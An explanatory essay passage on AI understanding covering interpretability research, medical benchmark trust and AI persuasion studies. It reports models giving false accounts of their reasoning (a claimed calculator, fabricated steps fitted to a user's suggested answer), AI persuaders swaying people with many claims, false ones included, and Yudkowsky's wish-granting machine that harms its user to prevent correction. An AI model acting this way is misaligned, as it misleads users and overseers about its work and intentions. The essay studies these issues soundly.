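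These neurons record the sum as a position on several circles, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 places. On the circle with five places, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but the circle with 20 places separates them. The circle with two places records whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons that record this, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the correct sum.

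This method is human-like in its overall steps but not in how it does the addition. Many people would also turn June into 6, add 8 and subtract 12, but nobody adds 6 and 8 by reading positions on six circles.

The model still makes mistakes with months despite having the adder. On questions that cover at most one full cycle, it answered 97% of hour questions, 92% of weekday questions and 82% of month questions correctly, and most of its mistakes involved going past the end of the cycle. When it answered a month question incorrectly, such as one about twenty months after October, transplants still recovered the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed at a later step. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the model turns sums into months, and they studied only one model.

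### The question about the pregnant patient

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom to ask her about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name.

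The graph showed that features for the patient's condition activated features for pre-eclampsia, which then activated features for its other signs. This route is less direct than choosing these answers because they often appear in texts near words such as "pregnant" and "headache". Pregnancy contributed most to the pre-eclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active.

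When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the features for other signs of the condition became less active. The model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. If the model had produced "visual disturbances" directly from the words of the prompt, suppressing the pre-eclampsia features should have made little difference.

This is good evidence that the model connected the symptoms through the disease, going from the first signs to pre-eclampsia and from pre-eclampsia to further signs. A doctor makes these connections too, but also knows something about why pre-eclampsia affects the eyes and kidneys. The researchers do not report finding any such causal connections in the model.

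They chose a textbook case, and some of their other examples were less clear. In one, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. However, the features for such a blockage received only weak input from the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or had been influenced by one of them being immediately life-threatening. The model suggested good questions for both patients, but the researchers could say how it had reached one only in the pregnant woman's case.

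### Understanding as sound circuitry

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann use these cases to explain what understanding in a language model would be. They call a set of features, connections and circuits sound for a task if it mirrors the parts of the subject that matter for the task, and not by accident, and if it reliably produces correct answers when the model applies it properly and it determines the output. Soundness comes in degrees and does not require the model to work as a person would.

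On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if

- it contains sound circuitry for the task
- the case activates that circuitry
- the circuitry works on the right version of the problem
- its result controls what the model outputs.

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to meet these conditions for 36 + 59. It falsely reported carrying the one, which is a reason not to rely on its explanation. The false report doesn't count against the model meeting the conditions, because it may use separate mechanisms to add and to explain, as Queloz and Beckmann suggested about GPT-4o's rhyme.

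Llama's mistake about which month comes twenty months after October is harder to classify. The model reached the correct sum, 30, but not the correct month, June. If it had no good way to turn 30 into June, Queloz and Beckmann would say it lacked depth, meaning that the circuitry itself is not accurate or general enough. If it had a good way but something else outweighed it, they would say it lacked hold, meaning that good circuitry does not reliably govern the output. More training on dates might help in either case, but better coordinating what the model already has would help only if the problem is hold.

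They also name two mistakes in interpreting what is found inside a model. One is the localisation fallacy, in which someone finds that a sound circuit a model uses for a task is inactive in some cases, and concludes that the model doesn't understand what it is doing there. The model may have another sound circuit for those cases. Queloz and Beckmann cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), in which researchers searched the small model GPT-2 for a set of connections that could perform a task by itself. They repeated the search twenty times, discouraging the reuse of connections already identified, and found several such sets with little in common.

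The heuristic exclusion fallacy is concluding that an answer does not come from understanding because it depends partly on a crude rule of thumb. That inference is often reasonable with people. A pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" probably doesn't understand the problem. But the rough estimate of 92 also came from a crude rule, and that rule was part of a sound way to add.

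Both warnings are fair, but neither is evidence that a model understands. If a known circuit is inactive, the model might have another one, or it might be guessing. Sometimes a model does answer mainly by a crude rule. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that learned to reliably tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It relied on actors' names, and changing the name in a review often reversed its answer. To count a heuristic as part of a sound method, researchers must find what makes up for its weaknesses, as the last digit made up for the rough estimate in the sum.

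### How far the traces can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases that worked, and call these a biased sample. A clear chain of steps from symptoms to disease is easier to recognise than many weak associations, so the method may fail more often when an answer comes from those associations. The published cases show that a model can work through a chain of steps, but not how often it does.

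The graphs also don't show why the model draws information from certain earlier words at each step, because the method takes that selection as given. Even in the successful cases, Lindsey and colleagues think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

To get clear effects from suppressing features, researchers often have to push the model's activity far outside its normal range. When Feucht and colleagues changed the sums on Llama's circles directly, they used a scaling factor of ten, which they take as a sign that other parts of the model may be counteracting the change. A changed answer shows that a feature can affect the output, but not necessarily how much it does so in ordinary use. This objection applies less to the transplants, because the inserted activity came from the model's own processing of another question.

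Anthropic was studying its own model, but others have since used the method. According to Neuronpedia, a website for research on how models work internally, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have worked together to replicate and extend the work.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B are small models from 2024. Queloz and Beckmann argue that if small models can form sound circuits, larger ones should be able to, and they cite evidence that larger models tend to generalise better. They admit that a model able to form general procedures may not actually form and use them. They also accept that the largest models are too complex for anyone to reverse-engineer completely, but think it may be enough to examine how a model does one type of task.

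Some sceptics would not be persuaded by any number of successful traces. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes their objection that any system that predicts text efficiently will develop internal states that correlate with the things the text is about, so finding a state that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge does not show that the state is *about* the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the state must also affect what the model does. When researchers at Anthropic greatly increased the activity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model brought almost every conversation back to the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, claimed to be the bridge.

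This shows that the feature is more than a by-product, but a sceptic can reply that it has no more meaning than the voltages in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's AND gate. Beckmann and Queloz have a stronger argument where the connections between features match those in the subject matter, as they did for pre-eclampsia. A sceptic can still answer that the model has matched medical texts, which were about the disease only because doctors wrote them. Tracing the model's computation cannot settle that dispute, but the match is useful on either view to someone choosing what to ask the patient next, provided the texts were right.

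The labels can also mislead. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" misled themselves about what it did. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it had to do with understanding. The pre-eclampsia label passes that test fairly well, because suppressing the group would still have turned the model from signs of one disease to a symptom of another if the group had been called G0034. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels before measuring the effects of suppression.

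### Whether written reasoning matches the computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku described its addition only after giving the answer. Many newer models write out a chain of thought first. This text becomes part of the input they use to produce the answer, so it might seem a better record of how they got there.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning sometimes matches its internal computation. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the graph showed that it really used the square root of 64. They also gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. In one version, the model claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the prompt said that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by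 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested different final answers, the model changed its written steps to reach them. Suggesting an answer to the square root problem did not change the model's result.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several other studies. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Even a model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct answer. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a written chain of thought. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps some leading open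 models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions.

Kambhampati concludes that the written steps are more like "mumblings" than a record of reasoning. His working hypothesis is that they work by making the model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training, much as people mutter to jog their memories.

The studies do not support that conclusion equally. The experiment with dots shows that a model can benefit from extra text with no content, perhaps because each additional token allows more computation. It does not show that ordinary written steps have no content. A step with little effect on the answer may also be part of honest reasoning, as when a person checks a sum and finds no mistake. The result with irrelevant steps is stronger evidence, because if the model had been following its written reasoning, wrong steps should have led to more wrong answers.

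A study that Queloz and Beckmann describe suggests that a reasoning model's written steps are at least connected to its internal activity. Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found that the steps fell into a few types, such as planning, checking and going back to correct a mistake. Each type had its own pattern of internal activity, and the patterns already existed in the model before it was trained to reason. The researchers closed most of the performance gap between the earlier model and the reasoning model by nudging the earlier one towards the right type of step at each point. So it matters which type of step comes next, even if the sentences don't accurately describe how the model carries it out.

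Researchers disagree about whether the findings apply to the best current systems. Several of the studies used smaller, open models, and everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative results about such models may not carry over. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed some of the critical papers from 2025 and said that the company's model reasons "like a human would". As evidence, he pointed to the chain of thought from a model that solved a well-known mathematical problem in May 2026. OpenAI had published only a summary of it, rewritten by two experts with the help of another model. OpenAI has not released the original chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy, so outsiders can't check Bubeck's claim.

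A reader can't tell from the text alone whether a model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested asking the pregnant patient about her vision, then added that her symptoms strongly suggested pre-eclampsia. This explanation and the one it gave for the sum were equally plausible, but only the explanation of the diagnosis matched what the researchers found inside the model.

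## Whether a good track record is enough to trust an answer

At best, doctors who consult a model know how often it has been right before. They can't trace its computation as Anthropic's researchers did. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who has a puzzling patient and gets an intriguing diagnosis from a model. She knows that the model scored 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnosis, and she has to decide whether to act on its answer.

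### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how little the 95% reveals. Suppose model A is right in 98% of common cases and 68% of unusual ones, and model B is right in 95% of both. If u is the share of unusual cases in a test, model A's score in per cent is

98(1 − u) + 68u = 98 − 30u,

while model B's is always 95.

| Share of unusual cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 95% |
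| 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 100% | 68% | 95% |

If a tenth of the benchmark's cases are unusual, both models score 95%, so the doctor can't tell from the score which one she has. But her patient is unusual, and model A gets about one in three such patients wrong, while model B gets one in twenty wrong. Doctors are also likely to consult a model mostly about cases they find hard, so a model like A may do worse in use than on the benchmark.

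Average scores on real benchmarks hide similar differences. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations that 262 physicians helped develop. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the best models doubled their average scores on it within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that models earned near-perfect scores on the content of medical guidelines. But in realistic cases, they usually spotted the abnormality and seldom stated the relevant evidence or made the recommendation physicians had specified.

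### The case for judging by results

On the performance-only view, the remedy is more detailed testing. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 cases are unusual, model A will get about 68 of those right and model B about 95, a difference far too large to be luck. The tester can report the two scores separately without asking what either model understands.

Queloz and Beckmann say that people practise this view more often than they defend it in print. They cite two defenders, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and the philosopher Maya Krishnan. In the podcast *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (January 2025), Carlini said that whether models reason depends entirely on how one defines reasoning. He prefers to check whether a model does what its user wants. If it did the right thing "in all of the cases", he wouldn't much care whether it had reasoned or used a lookup table. By this standard,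 LOOK-UP would be as good as EQUATION if its table contained every entry anyone would ever need.

Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. She added that people usually want it as a means to another goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and can often pursue that goal directly. Krishnan was writing about whether people can understand a model, not whether the model understands anything. But her argument carries over fairly well, since a doctor who wants accurate diagnoses should check for accuracy.

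The best support for the view comes from medicine. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) describes a consistency argument made by the philosopher Alex John London, among others, that people should judge models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. They use such drugs because there is good evidence that patients get better.

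Doctors have sometimes relied on explanations that seemed good but turned out to be wrong. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting more cancer, and dying more often, than those who took neither. An evaluator who trusts a model because its internal workings seem medically sound could make the same kind of mistake.

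The doctor should also compare the model with what she would do without it. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at tasks where statistical methods often do better. If she would diagnose only 60% of such patients correctly on her own, even model A would be an improvement.

Some uses of AI don't require anyone to trust the model. According to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the computer scientist Stratos Idreos foresees specialised models that identify cures for rare diseases without knowing what disease is. He says this would certainly be useful, whether or not it counts as understanding. Researchers would still test a proposed cure before making it widely available. The doctor is in a similar position if a quick, safe test can confirm the diagnosis, but her decision is hard when she has to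 act without one.

### The reintroduction argument

Queloz and Beckmann reply with what they call the reintroduction argument, which says that people who drop the question of understanding soon bring it back under another name. They first point out that a model can score 95% by relying on shortcuts, as the models that answered X-ray questions without images did. The doctor might therefore look at the model's record with real patients like hers, but she would have to decide which patients those are. Matching symptoms isn't enough, because different diseases can cause the same symptoms and one disease can affect people differently. Which similarities matter depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she was asking the model.

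Testing by type of case has the same problem. Suppose that nine tenths of the unusual cases involve a single rare disease and the rest involve two diseases at once. Model B could be right in all of the single-disease cases and only half of the two-disease cases, and still score 95% on unusual cases. A tester who didn't think to separate the two groups would miss this weakness. The tester also can't test every type separately, because ten yes-or-no facts about a patient already give 1,024 types.

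Queloz and Beckmann conclude that past success is a reason for trust only if something inside the model persists from the old cases to the new one. The doctor therefore has to ask about the process that produces the answers. They list questions she might ask, each of which matches an account of understanding:

- Do the model's answers depend on the things that would make a difference to the disease? (causal accounts)
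- Does it stay right when irrelevant details change, and in cases that are really new? (ability accounts)
- Does its diagnosis fit what it says about the disease's course, complications and treatment? (accounts based on seeing connections)
- Has it compressed its cases into an underlying rule? (compression accounts)

They use the same argument against people who say that models only match patterns. Only some pattern-matching deserves trust, and to tell which, the doctor has to ask whether the patterns reflect the causes of the disease or only superficial correlations. They think this is the same as the distinction between understanding and parroting. The doctor could not draw it from a complete mathematical description of the model, because the same description covers a correct diagnosis and a ludicrous one.

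Carlini's interview partly supports them. He says he doesn't like talking about what models do internally, but he explained that a chess-playing language model had impressed him because it must contain something that accurately models the world, and that it had "a relatively good understanding" of the position. He also described a failure that a record of legal moves would not have predicted. When he used the notation found in old chess books, the model wrote moves that looked right but had nothing to do with the board. Carlini advises training models on the kind of data they will be used on. That requires knowing which differences between cases affect a model's performance, and few people would have guessed that notation mattered so much.

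### Understanding or reliability on new cases

A defender of the performance-only view can accept all the doctor's questions as questions about reliability. Someone assessing a home pregnancy test also asks whether the result depends on the right hormone, and whether it will still be correct for a woman taking a certain medicine, though nobody thinks the test strip understands pregnancy. The strip does only one thing, while the doctor wants connected answers about a whole disease, but the defender can test for that too, by asking the model about complications and treatment and marking the answers.

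Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on how much "understanding" includes. Freeborn proposes a thin definition, which requires little beyond reliable predictions that don't come from memorisation. Under that definition, the doctor does need to know whether the model understands. But people who say understanding doesn't matter usually mean more than this, such as grounding or consciousness, and the argument doesn't show that the doctor needs the model to have those. It does show that she needs some reason to expect the model's past success to continue with this patient. Carlini's remark leaves out that need because it is about a model that is right in all cases, which would have no unknown cases left.

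Queloz and Beckmann's alternative, looking for sound circuitry, also has difficulties. Circuitry is sound only for a stated range of cases, so the doctor would still have to decide whether her patient is similar enough to those cases to fall within the range. Judging whether the circuitry mirrors a disease also requires knowing how the disease works. Doctors know enough about pre-eclampsia for that, but not about an illness that nobody yet understands.

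Looking inside a model has one advantage over relying on its track record: researchers can do it while the model is handling the new case. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps predict mistakes. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. The researchers started from a mechanism already known to produce the model's correct answers, in which it compares the price with each limit. They then made the questions unfamiliar, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and the model became less accurate.

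For each unfamiliar question, the researchers copied the part of the model's activity that held the comparisons and inserted it while the model processed earlier questions it had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the unfamiliar question, the usual mechanism was probably at work, and the researchers predicted that the answer was right. The score measured how well these predictions ranked right answers above wrong ones. Across five tasks, the method improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. On familiar questions, methods of this kind did about as well as using the model's own confidence, or slightly better.

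This is good evidence that internal checks can help when a track record is least informative. But they work only for tasks whose mechanism researchers have already identified, at least in part, and nobody has done this for diagnosis in general. Defenders of the performance-only view can also welcome the result, because Huang and colleagues validated their method by comparing its predictions with the model's actual answers, so an internal check can itself be judged by its track record.

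### Whether field trials would settle it

The doctor would learn far more from a large trial with many kinds of patient than from a benchmark. Such a trial can also reveal failures that an inspection of the model would miss. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Three models from 2024 identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers gave them the written case. When people described the problem in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%, and people with a model did no better than people without one. The models often named the right condition at some point but failed to ask for a missing detail. They evidently had the medical knowledge, so an inspection that found sound circuitry for the disease would have been falsely reassuring.

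Trials can put patients at risk. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ratings were accurate because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma might have died. London argues that the network predicted deaths well under ordinary care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested. He is right, and a trial of that decision would have exposed the danger, but perhaps only after patients had died. The researchers avoided this by asking what the low ratings depended on. They preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct.

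Trials are also rare. Sivanathan and colleagues report that only 19 of the 4,609 studies in one review were prospective randomised trials with real-world data. Studies with real patients often leave out the hardest cases. One enrolled a hundred urgent-care patients, but only after clinic staff had decided that they didn't need emergency care. In another, a system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's 96.3% of the time, but that figure covered only cases in which the system's confidence met a threshold. In the other cases, the rate was 87.0%. Sivanathan and colleagues are arguing for stricter tests, and many of them work at a company, Atman Labs. They therefore had reason to pick striking examples, but the exclusions are in the published studies.

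For some patients, an adequate trial is practically impossible. To rule out an error rate above 5% with the usual 95% confidence, a tester needs at least 59 cases, all answered correctly, since

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

If a condition affects one patient in 10,000, a trial would need about 590,000 patients to include 59 who have it. By the time the trial had enrolled that many, the developer would probably have replaced the model. A drug trial stays relevant for longer because the drug doesn't change.

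This gap most affects people with rare or unclear illnesses. Hospitals that use the model anyway expose these patients to errors that nobody has measured, but waiting for a trial that will never take place would leave some of them without a correct diagnosis that the model could have given. Having a clinician review the advice offers only limited protection. In a study of sixteen Kenyan clinics that Sivanathan and colleagues describe, a system's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, at least in part, 59% of the time, though follow-up found no patient harmed by it.

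### What to check before deployment

Someone who judges by results would want an evaluator to define the decision the model will support, then test the model on data from several hospitals and score it separately for different kinds of patient. The evaluator would then look for conditions in which the model becomes inaccurate and run a trial comparing its use with ordinary care. Hospitals would use the model only for the decisions tested and keep auditing it. Carlini expects models to remain unreliable for the foreseeable future, and also wants the rest of the system designed so that one wrong answer can't cause a disaster.

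Queloz and Beckmann recommend that evaluators look for sound circuitry in the model and determine the range of real cases in which it controls the output. Where this evidence is incomplete, as it is for the largest models, they recommend testing the model on difficult new cases and changing the wording, both in ways that should affect the answer and in ways that shouldn't. They would also test whether the model can explain, predict and find errors as well as it can answer.

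Most of those substitute tests would suit a defender of the performance-only view just as well, because both sides want more than an overall score and would limit trust to a stated range of cases. Either side could use a test that Sivanathan and colleagues also report, in which they withheld more and more of the histories of 1,000 simulated headache patients. Models should be much more cautious when 80% of a history is missing than when it is complete, but the share of cases they flagged as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

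The two sides would disagree about a model with excellent trial results and no known mechanism. The performance-only view holds that it is ready for the patients it was tried on, and the history of aspirin suggests that this is right. A model with a convincing mechanism and no trial deserves less trust, given what happened with mastectomy, and Queloz and Beckmann themselves say that evidence of understanding is only a provisional reason for trust. Evidence about a model's internal workings is most useful for patients whom no trial can include in sufficient numbers, and the doctor's patient may well be one of them. Without a relevant trial or any evidence about how the model reached its diagnosis, the 95% is a reason to investigate the diagnosis, but hardly enough to begin a dangerous treatment.

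## Harm without understanding, and understanding without good conduct

A model that invents a diagnosis for an X-ray it never received can hurt a patient without understanding anything. It is less obvious that a model could talk people out of their opinions without understanding the subject or the people.

### Models that debate well and judge debates badly

In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) had models debate with people and with each other, then tested models on the transcripts. In 28 debates, a person argued with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had given rules for educational debates. The rules listed the moves a debater could make, such as asserting, challenging or withdrawing a claim. The model also had to infer and write down its opponent's beliefs and strategy. In ten more debates, a person argued with ChatGPT, which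 didn't have the rules. In the remaining 13, two models argued with each other.

People chose their own topics, preferably ones they felt strongly about. The topics ranged from whether cats are better than dogs to whether cannabis should be legal in the UK.

The detailed figures come from a July 2025 preprint, in which de Wynter and Yuan report that 11% of the people who faced the model with the rules, about three out of 28, said they had changed their minds. The figure for ChatGPT was 3%, which is hard to interpret because in a group of ten, one person would already be 10%. The preprint also gives conflicting figures for how often people won.

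The researchers then turned the transcripts into audio, with similar voices for both sides, and played them to three groups of five listeners. The group that didn't know AI was involved reported a change of position 62% of the time. The figure was about 34% for listeners who knew that at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and 35% for those who knew which speakers were AIs. With only five people in each group, a few unusually open-minded listeners could account for much of this difference. The effect was also weaker in the surveys before and after each debate, where agreement with the topic shifted slightly in the first group and not at all in the other two.

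To test comprehension, de Wynter and Yuan asked five professional annotators to extract the arguments from each transcript. The annotators judged whether each argument had reasons behind it, whether those reasons were relevant and consistent, and whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments. They also scored each argument's strength and named a winner. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 then did the same task.

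The models sometimes chose the same label as the annotators up to 81% of the time, but that can happen by chance if one label is very common. Suppose the annotators and a model each call 90% of arguments "relevant", but do so independently of each other. They will still agree

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the time. Researchers correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

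which is 0 in this example and 1 for perfect agreement. De Wynter and Yuan used a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The annotators averaged 0.86 with one another on everything except the winner. The models' agreement with them ranged from 0 to 0.6, and no model averaged more than about 0.3. The annotators usually found that a speaker had given reasons for the thesis, for example, while all four models favoured the answer that there were none.

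The models were also inconsistent. Annotators chose the side they had given more points as the winner 73% of the time. The models did so 55% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 only 35%.

De Wynter and Yuan's experiment does not quite show what they conclude, that successful argument does not need understanding, because the models that failed the comprehension test were not the ones that had debated. The researchers used different models so that none would favour its own arguments, but as a result they never showed persuasion and poor comprehension in the same system.

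Labelling arguments is also a different skill from making them. GPT-4o could recognise a bad rhyme and still write one, and a model might similarly be able to answer an objection but label it badly. Millière and Rathkopf would want to rule out that explanation before concluding that the model lacked understanding. The results on who won are especially weak evidence, since the annotators' agreement on that question was only 0.41.

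A later study, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), supports the idea that models can be poor judges of persuasion. It compared models' judgments about which arguments would change someone's mind with what had actually changed people's minds, and all the models agreed only slightly with the human results. They gave too much weight to signs of credibility and closeness to the topic, and too little to novelty and emotional engagement. If models can't identify what persuades people, at least when asked, we need another explanation for why they persuade people so well.

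### How AI out-persuaded the experts

In the first three experiments of *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text chat with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, all instructed to rely on information.

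The researchers tried hard to give the human persuaders a good chance. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best to take part. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the policies, paid them to research these in advance and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted people's ratings, compared with a chat about something neutral, and how much further the AI systems shifted them:

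| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in ratings | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

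The last lead is based only on the AI results from the experiment with the coached debaters, while the others combine all three experiments. In the two experiments where the researchers compared individuals with the average AI result, no individual did better.

The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their scores rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

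The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, at which point the two were equally persuasive. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

The researchers think the AI's lead came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, which was about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

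This suggests that a model could be very persuasive with little insight into its listener by making more claims than anyone has time to check, some of which would probably be convincing. The researchers leave open whether the claims have a cumulative effect, whether making more of them raises the chance of including one that convinces the listener, or whether people just take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

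But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim, perhaps because they were better at choosing what to say to a particular person. Volume may explain why the AI beat the debaters, but it does not explain how the slowed AI kept up with some of the best debaters in the world. The slowed AI also had to produce relevant arguments, which may take some grasp of the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test for this.

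The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or having a neutral chat. Compared with people who had the neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

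Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up survey five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not carry over to people who would avoid such a conversation, or to persuaders the listener already trusts.

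Someone who changes their vote because of an AI system's false claim has been misled, whether or not the system understood the claim. Only deliberate deception may require more of the system, as Keller and Eisenmann argue.

### Why safety thresholds refer to abilities

Developers of the most advanced models set thresholds of ability above which a model needs stronger protections. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, although the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced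 attackers.

Both thresholds concern what a model can do, which makes sense for this purpose. If an attacker uses a model to encrypt a hospital's records, the harm is the same whether or not the model knows what a hospital is. Testers also don't need to agree on what understanding is to check whether a model breaks into a system. If a company had to establish that a model understood chemistry before restricting it, a sceptic could argue that no language model would ever need restricting.

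Evidence about understanding can still help predict which harms will come next. The persuasion experiments were all in text, and the people who set thresholds need to know what will happen when models speak. The AI's lead should survive in speech if it comes from a good sense of what each listener cares about, but much of it should disappear if it comes from writing 294 words in under a second, because nobody can listen that fast.

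*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) provides a little evidence on this. It reports that models changed people's minds more than control conversations did, even when the two sides spoke and each recording was limited to 30 seconds, about 75 words at an ordinary speaking speed. This fits the result with the slowed AI, which was still persuasive. But only 24 people took part in the audio condition, they could also read a transcript, and the control conversations weren't meant to persuade anyone. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model would beat a skilled human speaker.

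Knowing that AI had shifted opinions would also have given little basis for predicting its effect on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier work, AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. They therefore changed the AI's instructions for the donation experiment, telling it to explain what a donation would achieve.

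Evidence from inside a model also matters when the model fails a test of a dangerous ability. The models that failed to balance brackets already had mechanisms for doing it. A tester who looked only at their outputs would have missed this. That mistake is harmless with brackets, but if the task were designing a weapon, it might lead a developer to release the model, and someone else might then find a way to bring out the ability.

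People who hold the performance-only view can answer that testers should give the model better instructions, more time and further training before concluding that it can't do something. That is good advice, and it fits thresholds based on ability. But testers can't try every condition, and unlike the doctor, they can't wait to see how the model does in use, because by then it may already have caused harm. An idea of how the model works helps them decide which conditions to try first.

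### The genie that knows what you meant

So a model might do harm without understanding. Conversely, one might hope that a model that understands what people want will behave well. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an influential story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bears on this hope. It describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be farther from the building's centre, and the machine can satisfy that request by hurling her out. Adding a button for him to press if he regrets the result doesn't help, because the machine can drop a burning beam on him before he presses it.

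Suppose the machine can see three possible plans. The distances here are invented:

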